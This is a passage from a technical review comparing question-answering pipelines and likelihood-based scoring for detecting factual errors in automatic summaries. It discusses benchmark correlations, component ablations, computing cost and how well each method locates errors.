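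Finally, two correct answers may have no words in common. For the same article, asking where the birds were found gave "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers are correct, but their word F1 is 0.

Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand to see how common these problems were:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
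| The question makes no sense | 8.75% |
| The question makes sense, but the summary doesn't answer it | 3.00% |
| Wrong answer from the summary | 1.75% |
| Wrong answer from the article | 32.50% |
| Both answers right, but in different words | 8.00% |

Wrong answers from the article are by far the most common problem. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions and found a somewhat lower rate, with the answering model behaving correctly on 78% of them. Both groups used versions of BERT, a model from 2018, so current models should do better.

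Because of these error rates, the pipeline averages its results instead of flagging a summary at the first mismatch. If each question had an independent 32.5% chance of a wrong answer from the article, a correct summary with ten questions would avoid a mismatch only 2% of the time. Averaging limits the effect of these wrong answers but also dilutes real errors, as it does with log probabilities. A summary with one wrong fact in ten could score 0.9, while a correct summary with three wrong answers in ten could score 0.7. Asking more questions reduces the noise. On QAGS-CNN, the correlation with human ratings rose from 41.6 with five questions to 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50 (Pearson, times 100).

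### Asking from the summary or from both texts

QAGS, the detector by Wang and colleagues, generates questions only from the summary. It takes ten spans, generates ten questions for each, and keeps the 20 most probable questions that pass the filter. It then answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers by word F1.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions generated from the source. Their precision score uses questions from the summary, much as QAGS does. Their recall score is for the set $Q_x$ of questions from the source. With $y$ for the summary and $w_q$ for the importance of a question $q$,

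$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_x} w_q \bigl(1 - p(\text{no answer} \mid y, q)\bigr)}{\sum_{q \in Q_x} w_q}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The weights come from a classifier that predicts whether a human-written summary would answer the question.

Recall is a sensible way to measure whether a summary covers the important points, but a poor way to detect factual errors. It checks only whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this approach so that "ACL" could match "Association for Computational Linguistics", and they acknowledge the drawback. In one of their examples, the question is where the Changing of the Guard was held, and the answer in the article is Buckingham Palace. A summary that gives St James's Palace would get as much credit as a correct one, while a summary that omits the place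 would lose credit despite containing no error.

Their results show the cost. The table gives Pearson correlations, times 100, with human ratings of consistency:

| Questions generated from | SummEval | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| Source only | 30.5 | 13.9 |
| Both, equal weights | 43.7 | 30.4 |
| Both, learned weights | 42.0 | 29.0 |

QuestEval's main addition, a second set of questions, makes it worse at detecting factual errors. It does help with ratings of relevance, raising the correlation on SummEval from 22.2 with questions from the summary alone to 39.2 with the full method.

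### QAFactEval's component study

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) went back to generating questions only from the summary and tested several options for each stage. They started from the best combination they had found, replaced one component at a time, and measured balanced accuracy on the validation part of the SummaC benchmark. The best combination scored 77.5%.

| Component | Best choice | Replacement | Score |
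|---|---|---|---|
| Answer spans | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4 |
| Question generator | BART trained on QA2D | BART trained on SQuAD | 74.3 |
| | | T5 trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |
| Answer comparison | Retrained LERC | Original LERC | 71.8 |
| | | Word F1 | 71.7 |
| | | Exact match | 68.4 |
| Unanswerable questions | Filter and penalty | No filter | 73.8 |
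| | | No penalty | 72.1 |
| | | Neither | 67.4 |

QA2D and SQuAD are collections of questions with answers, and LERC is a model that rates how similar two answers are. The filter removes questions that the summary doesn't answer. The penalty gives a score of zero when the source has no answer, instead of using the model's best guess.

The largest drop, 11.1 points, comes from asking only about names. A summary in the benchmark contains three names on average and more than ten noun phrases. But this mistake is easy to avoid, and the other two ways of choosing spans lower the score by only 1.8 points. Fabbri and colleagues instead stress question generation and the handling of unanswerable questions, where bad choices each lower the score by about ten points.

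The best question generator is less fluent than some of the others, but its questions are longer (about 17 tokens against about 10) and take most of their words from the summary. For a summary about the football pundit Paul Merson, it wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The question is ungrammatical, but it got the right answer, "Townsend's call-up". A more fluent generator wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" and got "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30 for similarity.

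The penalty matters most for intrinsic errors. If a summary says that Vanessa is waiting at the airport, the pipeline may ask "Where is Vanessa waiting?" A model that has to answer will probably pick "the airport", which matches the summary, so the error goes undetected. The penalty can also lower the score of a correct statement. For an article about the band Twisted Sister, the model wrongly found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?", so the statement scored zero. The model's best guess, "Twisted Sister", would have scored 0.80.

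Changing the answering model made little difference in Fabbri and colleagues' study, which seems odd given how many wrong answers Wang and colleagues found. This may be because Fabbri and colleagues always used Electra-large to decide whether a question had an answer, and varied only the model that supplied the answer. But Wang and colleagues also found that models with better scores on a standard question-answering test didn't improve QAGS. Perhaps many wrong answers come from questions that are hard for even a better model to answer out of context.

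Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested the original LERC with FEQA and found it no better than word F1. LERC can match "paramedics" with "emergency responders" (it scores the pair 0.62, while word F1 scores it 0), but summarisation systems copy so much that such cases are rare. In QAFactEval, the original LERC and word F1 also perform almost equally. The gain of almost six points appears only after retraining LERC on a stronger base model.

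Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because Fabbri and colleagues chose the cut-offs on 80% of the validation data and tested on the rest, which includes only about 16 faulty summaries from SummEval. On the separate test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%, a gap too large to be explained by a few lucky cases. These figures aren't fully comparable with the original SummaC results, because Fabbri and colleagues changed the labels in one of the six collections.

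### What the models need to learn from

The question generator and the answering model can both learn from passages with questions and answers. The answering model learns to produce the answer from the passage and the question, while the generator learns to produce the question from the passage and the answer. QAGS trains its generator on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, and its answering model on SQuAD 2.0, which is based on Wikipedia. QA2D pairs statements with questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" with "When was Sally born?"

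The answering model also needs examples of questions without an answer. SQuAD 2.0 has these, but people wrote them to look answerable, whereas in a pipeline the answer is often simply missing. Scialom and colleagues therefore added questions paired with random passages, which raised QuestEval's correlation on QAGS-XSUM from 28.5 to 30.4.

Comparing answers by word F1 takes no training. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an existing entailment model, which can match "LA" with "Los Angeles". This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.3% on labelled replies from dialogue systems. LERC needs more specific data, and was trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are.

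None of these collections has labels for whether a summary is correct, so the pipeline is unsupervised in the sense used here, but it still relies on a lot of human labelling. LERC's ratings come closest to factual error labels, because deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is a large part of deciding whether a summary is correct. QAFactEval also uses labelled summaries to choose its components and cut-offs, and the SummaC validation set contains more than 5,000 of them.

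### Prompting one language model for every stage

Newer pipelines replace the trained components with a large language model and a prompt for each stage. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates "why" and "how" questions as well as questions about names, dates and places. The "why" and "how" questions could catch link errors that questions built from noun phrases miss. For example, "Why will Vanessa book the flight?" could test the false claim that she will book it because students are returning. The system also gives the summariser a list of the mismatched answers so that it can revise the summary.

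Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, generate yes-or-no questions, which make the answers trivial to compare and can test verbs. For example, the answer to "Did Marshall accept Lilly's offer?" is "yes" based on the faulty summary and should be "no" based on the chat. If the answer is "unknown" based on the source but "yes" or "no" based on the summary, they count the statement as a hallucination instead of a contradiction. However, GPT-3.5 at first wrote almost only questions with the answer "yes", and a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will often give matching answers by luck.

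Neither design guarantees that a question isolates one fact. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) discuss a summary that says a man died of measles, although the article does not establish the cause of death. Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" for the span "a man". The span is correct, but the question contains the error, so the pipeline marks the wrong phrase. Cattan and colleagues split the statement into "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? From measles". They then check whether the source supports each pair as a whole, so they do not need to answer any question from the source.

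## Scoring against question answering on accuracy, cost and locating errors

A question-answering pipeline needs several trained models, while a likelihood method needs only one. The extra models would be worth using if they made the detector more accurate or better at locating the incorrect words.

### Accuracy on dialogue summaries

Zhu and colleagues ran QAFactEval on DiaSumFact, which allows a comparison with EnDeRanker on the same sentences. They flagged a span if the answer from the dialogue differed too much from it. They based the error class on the span's grammatical role, as EnDeRanker does. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row is the average without the easy "no error" class.

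| Class | QAFactEval | EnDeRanker, all six scoring models | EnDeRanker, BART tuned on SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.68 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.67 |
| Entity | 0.45 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.35 |
| Circumstance | 0.23 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.03 |
| Predicate | 0.00 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.21 |
| Coreference | 0.11 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.21 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.25 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average of the five error classes | 0.16 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.16 |

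Scoring and question answering are effectively tied on macro F1, because the 0.01 difference between them is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between the five parts of the data. Both also average 0.16 on actual errors, only slightly above the 0.15 that a detector would get by flagging every sentence for every type of error.

They find different errors, though. QAFactEval asks only about names and noun phrases, so it never flags a verb. It does better on times and places, probably because a question doesn't need a long list of alternatives. The question "When is the flight?" can expose a wrong time even if the chat mentions only one other. (The 0.23 is shaky, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between parts.)

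This suggests using each detector for the classes it is good at. The F1 for a class depends only on the flags for that class, so the combined result can be calculated from the table. Taking the flags for entity and circumstance errors from QAFactEval and the rest from EnDeRanker would give an average F1 of 0.22 over the error classes. That figure is a bit optimistic, because the detector for each class was chosen using the test scores. The ensembles that Zhu and colleagues built from four detectors gained much less. The better one, a logistic regression, reached a macro F1 of 0.26 and still scored 0.00 on predicate errors.

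This comparison may understate QAFactEval's performance. Zhu and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for the similarity of two answers, and 0.5 worked best. The similarity model rates answers from 1 to 5, and a question that the dialogue doesn't answer gets 0, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the pipeline probably flags unanswerable questions and little else. That may matter less than it seems, because Fabbri and colleagues found that checking only whether the source answers each question gave a balanced accuracy of 73.3% on the SummaC validation data, against 77.5% for the full pipeline.

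### Accuracy on news summaries

Papers that propose likelihood methods tend to report that they beat question answering. On QAGS-CNN, She and colleagues give correlations of 0.71 for BARTScore, 0.73 for CoP and 0.55 for the question-answering detector QAGS. On the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK, BARTScore and CoP both have a correlation of 0.56, and QAGS has 0.30. The gap is proportionally wider for coreference errors, where BARTScore has a correlation of 0.29 and QAGS 0.10.

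QAGS is an early pipeline, however. Fabbri and colleagues compared BARTScore with two later ones (Pearson correlations):

| Collection | BARTScore | QuestEval | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| FRANK-CNN | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SummEval | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| FRANK-XSUM | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| XSumFaith | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

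BARTScore beats QAFactEval only on QAGS-CNN, by 0.05, which could be chance with 235 summaries. It does worst on XSum, where even QuestEval beats it on all three collections. Correcting for the language prior helps on XSum, but the scores She and colleagues report for CoP, 0.27 on QAGS-XSUM and 0.23 on FRANK-XSUM, are still well below QAFactEval's. The claim that likelihood correlates better with human ratings than question answering does therefore holds mainly against older question-answering pipelines on CNN/DailyMail summaries.

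For yes-or-no decisions, two papers give opposite answers about BARTScore and QuestEval. These are balanced accuracies on the six SummaC collections, in percent:

| Collection | BARTScore, Jia and colleagues | QuestEval, same paper | BARTScore, Fabbri and colleagues | QuestEval, same paper | QAFactEval, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 62.5 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 75.1 |
| SummEval | 66.7 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 80.9 |
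| FRANK | 80.2 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Polytope | 57.3 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| FactCC | 68.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 84.1 |
| XSumFaith | 56.9 | 62.1 | 53.3 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| Average | 65.3 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 77.8 |

QuestEval scores higher than BARTScore on five of the six collections in the first paper, but BARTScore leads on five of the six in the second. The biggest change is on Polytope, where BARTScore rises by 23 points. Under the original SummaC labels, a Polytope summary is inconsistent if it leaves out something important. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled those summaries as consistent, which fits the definition of a factual error used here. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and lowers the score if the summary doesn't answer them, so detecting omissions improved its results under the old labels.

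Without Polytope, QuestEval leads by 2.2 points on average in the first paper and by 0.6 in the second. Jia and colleagues took their QuestEval figures from Laban and colleagues instead of running QuestEval themselves. Those figures differ from Fabbri and colleagues' by 3 to 4 points on CoGenSumm and SummEval, so I would call the comparison a draw.

QAFactEval beats both BARTScore and QuestEval by about nine points, so the choice of components matters more than the choice between those two metrics. Fabbri and colleagues used labelled validation summaries to choose QAFactEval's components, but only to set a cut-off for BARTScore. Some of the nine points may come from that extra tuning.

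*TRUE* (2022) covers a wider range of texts. Its 11 datasets include dialogue replies, paraphrases and claims checked against Wikipedia. Question answering and entailment did significantly better than the other approaches. But the comparison used a version of BARTScore tuned on paraphrases, which Yuan and colleagues had already found worse at detecting factual errors in news summaries than the version tuned on CNN/DailyMail. The result therefore probably understates how well likelihood scoring can work on summaries.

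Long documents are an exception, where scoring did better than question answering. In *LongDocFACTScore* (2023), BARTScore had a reasonable correlation with human ratings of consistency even though it had to cut off the end of each document, while QuestEval had a low one. An extension of BARTScore that covers the whole document did best.

### Why correlation and detection can disagree

QAGS ratings are graded, so a summary with one wrong sentence out of four gets 0.75. A yes-or-no label groups this summary with one that is wrong throughout. An invented example with six summaries shows how much this difference can matter.

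| Human rating | Yes-or-no label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | faulty | −3.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.00 | faulty | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | faulty | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | faulty | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.00 | correct | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.00 | correct | −1.2 | 0.9 |

Detector A has a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, and detector B only 0.45. But B separates correct from faulty summaries perfectly, while A's balanced accuracy is at most 75% at any cut-off, because it can't distinguish a summary with one error from a correct one.

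An average log probability should behave somewhat like detector A. Many wrong words lower it a lot, but a single wrong word barely changes it. This may partly explain why BARTScore does so well on QAGS-CNN, where the ratings reward a detector for recognising very bad summaries. QAFactEval also averages, but over about ten questions instead of sixty tokens, so one error has more weight.

Mixing different kinds of summaries can have the opposite effect and make detection look easier than it is. BARTScore has a balanced accuracy of 80% on FRANK, but a correlation of only 0.15 on the XSum half. FRANK combines summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the XSum ones contain errors much more often. A scoring model tuned on CNN/DailyMail probably gives XSum summaries low scores for their style alone. It would then classify many summaries correctly without detecting their errors.

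*TRUE* makes a related objection to correlations computed over whole systems, which reveal little about how well a detector judges a single text. It reports AUC instead, which needs no cut-off. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) tests BARTScore and the question-answering detector Q² on summaries and other texts from the *TRUE* benchmark, and argues that AUC doesn't predict accuracy. A detector can rank texts well within every collection and still misjudge them in use if the right cut-off differs between collections.

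Choosing one cut-off that works for every kind of text is probably harder with likelihood than with question answering. A similarity of 1 between two answers means the same thing in any text, but an average log probability of −1.0 may be good for one kind of summary and bad for another. The SummaC results don't show this problem because each collection gets its own cut-off.

### Trained models and computing time

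QAFactEval uses a question generator with 400 million parameters, an answering model with 335 million and a comparison model with 355 million, about 1.1 billion in total. BARTScore uses one model with 400 million. EnDeRanker can use the same model, plus smaller tools that find the phrases and their grammatical roles. Xie and colleagues note that some languages don't have enough data to train the question models, and that errors at one stage of a pipeline carry over to the next.

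The computing each method needs can be compared on a 20-token sentence with five spans, a 300-token source and 20 alternatives for each span. Ranking has to score the original sentence and 100 altered ones. A question-answering pipeline like QAFactEval runs a model four times per span: to write the question, to check that the summary answers it, to answer it from the source, and to compare the answers. The token counts assume 17-token questions and a comparison model that reads the sentence but not the source.

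| Method | Model runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 1 | 320 |
| Contrastive score | 2 | about 640 |
| Ranking, source encoded every time | 101 | about 32,300 |
| Ranking, source encoded once | 1 encoder run, 101 decoder runs | about 2,300 |
| Question answering | 20 | about 2,200 |

If the source is encoded once, ranking takes about as much computation as question answering by this count. The question-answering pipeline can't reuse an encoded source in the same way, because its answering model processes the question and the source together and has to do so again for each question. With a news article of 1,000 tokens, ranking would process about 3,000 tokens and question answering about 5,700, although a longer source would also supply more alternatives to rank.

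Token counts are only a rough guide to running time. A model generates a question one token at a time, whereas forced decoding processes all the tokens of a sentence in parallel. A graphics card can also score many altered sentences at once, so ranking should in theory be quick.

In practice it was very slow. Zhu and colleagues needed around 40 hours on one Nvidia V100 for the 1,340 sentences of DiaSumFact, or about 107 seconds per sentence, even though they encoded each dialogue only once. With 101 versions of each sentence, that would be over a second per version, which seems far too long for one short sentence. Either there were many more than 20 alternatives per span or most of the time went on overhead.

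Zhu and colleagues scored one sentence at a time (a batch size of 1), so scoring the versions together is the obvious improvement. One could also reuse the computation for the words before the replaced phrase, which are the same in every version. They suggest checking fewer spans and using fewer alternatives, especially for noun phrases. They also tried smaller, distilled scoring models, but the results were worse.

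Question-answering pipelines are also slow, but much faster than EnDeRanker. Laban and colleagues timed several detectors on 503 news articles with one Quadro RTX 8000. QuestEval processed 22.7 articles per minute and the older FEQA 33.9, compared with about 435 for their own entailment method. QuestEval therefore took 2.6 seconds per summary, while EnDeRanker took about 40 times as long for a single sentence. The hardware and batch sizes differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

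Zhu and colleagues describe EnDeRanker as needing fewer resources than existing detectors. It does need fewer trained models, but it did not take less computing time as they ran it.

Scoring by plain likelihood is much faster than question answering. In *LongDocFACTScore*, BARTScore took 1 second to score 15 samples, its extended version took 8 seconds, and QuestEval, which uses question answering, took 160. Filling in blanks is also faster than asking questions. *Just ClozE!* reports that it cuts evaluation time by nearly 96%, which makes it about 25 times as fast.

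### Whether question answering can locate errors

A pipeline compares one phrase at a time, so a mismatch might show that the phrase is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on GD21 and CLIFF, two collections in which annotators had marked the wrong words in summaries by BART and, in CLIFF, also by PEGASUS. They counted a phrase as wrong if it contained at least one marked word. They looked only at names and noun phrases, which favours the pipelines.

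They compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with two other detectors. Exact match flags nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns that don't occur in the article. DAE is a trained model that judges whether the article supports the grammatical link between two words. The table gives F1 for phrases that both pipelines evaluated. The last row, which isn't in the paper, is an estimate based on the share of wrong phrases among all names and noun phrases.

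| Detector | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Flag every phrase | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

At locating errors, QuestEval was barely better than flagging everything, and exact match, which looks up words in the article, beat both QuestEval and QAFactEval. The difference between QAFactEval and exact match wasn't statistically significant on GD21, which has only 46 test summaries. On GD21, however, both question-answering pipelines were better than exact match and DAE at judging whole summaries. They often recognised a faulty summary but couldn't locate the error.

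The table omits one weakness of QAFactEval. It can't flag about 30% of names and noun phrases, because the questions for them fail its quality check and are discarded.

Kamoi and colleagues mainly blame questions that copy errors from the summary. One summary says that someone has collected matchbox labels for 15 years, but the article doesn't mention the 15 years. The question for the correct phrase "matchbox labels" is "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good answering model should find no answer in the article, so the pipeline wrongly flags "matchbox labels". This is the same problem as with "Who died of measles?", and a better answering model makes it worse.

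Question-answering metrics often generate questions that copy an error from the summary being checked. For faulty XSum summaries from CLIFF, 99% of QAFactEval's questions contained a copied error, compared with 48% of QuestEval's, which are shorter. For CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 45% and 26%.

It is less clear how much copied errors in the questions affect the results. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 93% of correct phrases when the question had no copied errors, and 65% when it contained an error from outside the article. On the XSum summaries from CLIFF, however, the figures were 65% and 64%. On GD21 they were 29% and 8%, so QAFactEval rejected most correct phrases even when the question had no copied errors. Copied errors explain part of the failure, but there must be other causes, such as vague questions and wrong answers.

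### Questions written by people

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by replacing QAFactEval's generated questions with 2,186 they wrote themselves, covering 793 phrases in 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, they wrote a short question, a long one and usually at least one in between. One summary was about the government putting £3m towards a planned hospital in Somerset. For the phrase "a new hospital", the short question was "What does the plan propose to build?" and the long one also mentioned the £3m and the government.

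The questions located errors no better than the automatic ones did at any of the three lengths. Long questions contained more errors copied from the summary, and short ones were often too vague to use with an article that contains much more than the summary. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that stronger models can't fix the problem.

They did get a significant improvement by choosing the best question for each phrase after the fact, and they take this to mean that most phrases have a question of the right length. I don't think it shows that, because they picked the highest-scoring question if the phrase was correct and the lowest-scoring one if it was wrong. This would improve the result even if scores varied randomly between questions.

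The experiment also kept QAFactEval's answering model, so it doesn't directly test what a much better model could do with short questions. But the conclusion seems right for the matchbox example and for questions with several correct answers in the article, because neither depends on the quality of the model.

One defence of the pipelines is that copied errors occur only in summaries that are already faulty, so a false alarm about one phrase doesn't make the verdict on the whole summary wrong. This fits the finding by Fabbri and colleagues that long questions work best on SummaC. However, the defence applies only to users who don't need to know which words are wrong.

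Another response is to change the method, as Cattan and colleagues did by checking each question together with its answer. Kamoi and colleagues themselves recommend something similar. They argue that a long question and its answer contain almost the whole sentence, so the pipeline is already doing a weak form of entailment and might as well use an entailment model.

### Whether scoring locates them better

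A likelihood method scores every token, including the verbs and prepositions that the pipelines skip. The best evidence that these scores are useful is still the test by She and colleagues on XSum summaries with marked words, where CoP beat plain likelihood. Across all the words, CoP had an F1 of 0.637, close to the 0.650 of a version of DAE trained on about 2,000 labelled summaries.

These figures are much higher than most of those in the table above, but they aren't directly comparable. The summaries came from older systems that made far more errors, and a high F1 is easier to get when wrong words are common. *TRUE* counts only 10% of the summaries in this collection as consistent. She et al. also set the cut-off so that CoP flagged about as many words as the annotators had marked, which a user couldn't do without labels.

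It is fairer to compare each method with simple word matching, which both papers include in some form. CoP beat a word-overlap baseline by 8.5 points, while QAFactEval was 9 to 15 points behind exact match. This favours scoring, but only tentatively, because the baselines and summaries differ. However, question answering did better on entity errors in DiaSumFact, where QAFactEval beat EnDeRanker. That test scores only which classes of error a detector finds in a sentence, so a detector can get credit for flagging the wrong name.

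Scoring has a problem similar to the copied-error problem, because the probability of each token depends on the earlier ones, including any that are wrong. In "Frank will go mushroom picking with Avril", the word "mushroom" should get a low probability, but "picking" is easy to predict after it. This may be why van der Poel and colleagues' correction singled out the first token of an unsupported stretch but not the later ones. A detector built on token scores may therefore find where an error begins but miss the rest of it.

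## How much the result depends on the scoring model

Most of the likelihood results so far come from a single model, BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. If other models gave very different results, a developer would need to find a good scoring model as well as a good method, and good scoring models are hard to recognise without labelled errors.

### Four models on the same summaries

She et al. computed plain likelihood and CoP with four scoring models on QAGS-CNN. One of them, BRIO, is a BART summariser also trained to rank candidate summaries by quality. The CoCo figures are those Xie et al. had published. All figures are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100.

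| Scoring model | Plain likelihood | CoCo | CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 71.42 | 58.84 | 73.01 |
| PEGASUS | 72.10 | 58.96 | 74.01 |
| BRIO | 56.03 | – | 65.97 |
| T5 | 43.82 | 56.13 | 69.29 |

Plain likelihood's score varies by 28 points across scoring models, and CoP's by 8. The gap between BART and PEGASUS is too small to distinguish from chance with 235 summaries, but T5's deficit is far too large to be chance.

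CoP improves on plain likelihood by less than 2 points with BART or PEGASUS, by 10 with BRIO and by 25 with T5, so the correction helps bad scorers much more than good ones. This makes sense if T5 gives low probabilities to correct summaries for a reason unrelated to the facts, such as unfamiliar formatting, because that would affect both runs and mostly cancel. The CoP paper doesn't specify which version of T5 was used. If it wasn't fine-tuned on news summaries, that alone might explain the low score.

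BRIO has the same architecture as BART, so its deficit of 15 points must come from its training. On SummEval, however, Son and colleagues got a slightly higher correlation from BRIO's plain likelihood than from BART's (Kendall's tau of 0.262 against 0.238, averaged over ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance). The correction reduced the differences between models there too. Across three models, the correlation ranged from 0.238 to 0.269 with plain likelihood, but only from 0.265 to 0.275 with HaRiM+.

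T5 also did better than BART and PEGASUS in another test, but only without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues compared scorers on translations into English from seven languages, using human translations as references. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.300 for the base size of T5, 0.281 for BART and 0.225 for PEGASUS. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, the choice of model hardly mattered, with averages of 0.305, 0.317 and 0.310 respectively.

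Xie and colleagues tested CoCo with four scorers on three collections. The BERT model here is a summariser with BERT as its encoder.

| Collection | BART | PEGASUS | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | 58.84 | 58.96 | 56.13 | 53.27 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 24.08 | 19.83 | 21.66 | 17.88 |
| SummEval | 42.04 | 43.38 | 42.98 | 39.36 |

BERT ranks last each time, while the order of the other three models changes. On QAGS-XSUM, the best rival detector in the same paper scored 20.04. CoCo beats that score only with BART or T5, and the margin could be due to chance.

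### Six scorers for EnDeRanker

Zhu and colleagues ran EnDeRanker with BART, PEGASUS and T5, using one version of each model tuned on CNN/DailyMail news and another tuned on SAMSum chats. The table gives F1 scores, followed in brackets by the standard deviation over the five parts of the data.

| Scoring model | Rank threshold | Entity | Predicate | Coreference | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
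| BART, news | 2 | 0.34 (0.07) | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.01) |
| BART, chats | 2 | 0.35 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.06) | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.24 (0.02) |
| PEGASUS, news | 3 | 0.37 (0.08) | 0.18 (0.05) | 0.14 (0.09) | 0.24 (0.01) |
| PEGASUS, chats | 2 | 0.37 (0.09) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.16 (0.11) | 0.24 (0.01) |
| T5, news | 3 | 0.35 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.02) |
| T5, chats | 3 | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.08) | 0.14 (0.03) | 0.24 (0.03) |

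Four of the six models tie for the highest macro F1, so there is no reason to prefer any one of them. There is weak evidence that the news version of T5 is worse than the rest. The largest gap is 0.03, but it is the largest of 15 gaps between pairs of models, and rounding could account for a third of it. A gap that size would be fairly convincing between two models picked in advance, since averaging over five parts makes the means more precise than the standard deviations suggest. Comparing the models part by part would be a sharper test, since all six ran on the same five parts, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the scores for each part.

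Tuning on chats seems to help with some classes of error. F1 for predicate and coreference errors rose with all three models, by 0.01 to 0.09, while F1 for entity errors hardly changed. Only T5's gain on coreference is clearly larger than the standard deviations, so the main evidence is that F1 rose in all six cases. T5 also gives the cleanest comparison, because its chat version is the news version with further training on SAMSum, whereas BART's chat version had also been trained on XSum.

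A plausible reason for the pattern is that chat summaries turn "my treat" into "offered" and "I" into "he" or a name. A model trained only on news summaries has had few examples of either change, but many of names. The advantage may be smaller for other kinds of dialogue, since more than half of the test sentences summarise SAMSum chats.

### Tuning on news, paraphrases and long documents

Fine-tuning makes a much bigger difference to BARTScore. Yuan and colleagues tested BART with pretraining only, after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, and after further training on paraphrases. The SummEval column gives Spearman correlations with the consistency ratings, and the QAGS columns give Pearson correlations.

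| Version of BART | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 | 0.311 |
| Tuned on news | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.382 |
| Tuned on news, then paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 | 0.401 |

Of the 373 pairs in Rank19, the pretrained model gets about 255 right and the news version about 312. BERTScore, which just compares word vectors, gets about 266. On this test, likelihood beats BERTScore only after the model has trained on human-written summaries.

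The paraphrase training used 30,000 examples and took less than an hour, yet the model then ranked about 18 fewer pairs correctly on Rank19. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because a summary isn't a paraphrase of its source. But the training improved the result on SummEval, and Son and colleagues found the same there. A quarter of SummEval's summaries come from extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article instead of writing new ones. Paraphrase training may raise the probability the model assigns to text that stays close to the source, which would help with those summaries.

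In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) tested more kinds of training data. Three annotators checked, sentence by sentence, 204 summaries of scientific papers from arXiv and 204 of US government reports (the GovReport dataset). The documents average over 6,000 tokens, so the researchers extended BART to read 8,000. They fine-tuned it on four datasets and measured the Pearson correlation between the likelihood each version assigned to a summary and the summary's share of correct sentences.

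| BART tuned on | arXiv summaries | GovReport summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| arXiv papers | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Government reports | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| BookSum (books) | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Koh and colleagues conclude that a scorer should be tuned on the kind of text it will judge. The GovReport column supports this well, but the arXiv column doesn't, because all four tuned versions are within 0.03 of each other. With 204 summaries, even the gap between the tuned versions and the untuned model could be due to chance. The untuned figure for GovReport is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 0.17 elsewhere.

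Half of the summaries came from BART models tuned on the same data as the tuned scorer, but this probably did not give the scorer an unfair advantage. PEGASUS made fewer errors than BART in most settings, so higher scores for BART's summaries should have lowered the correlation.

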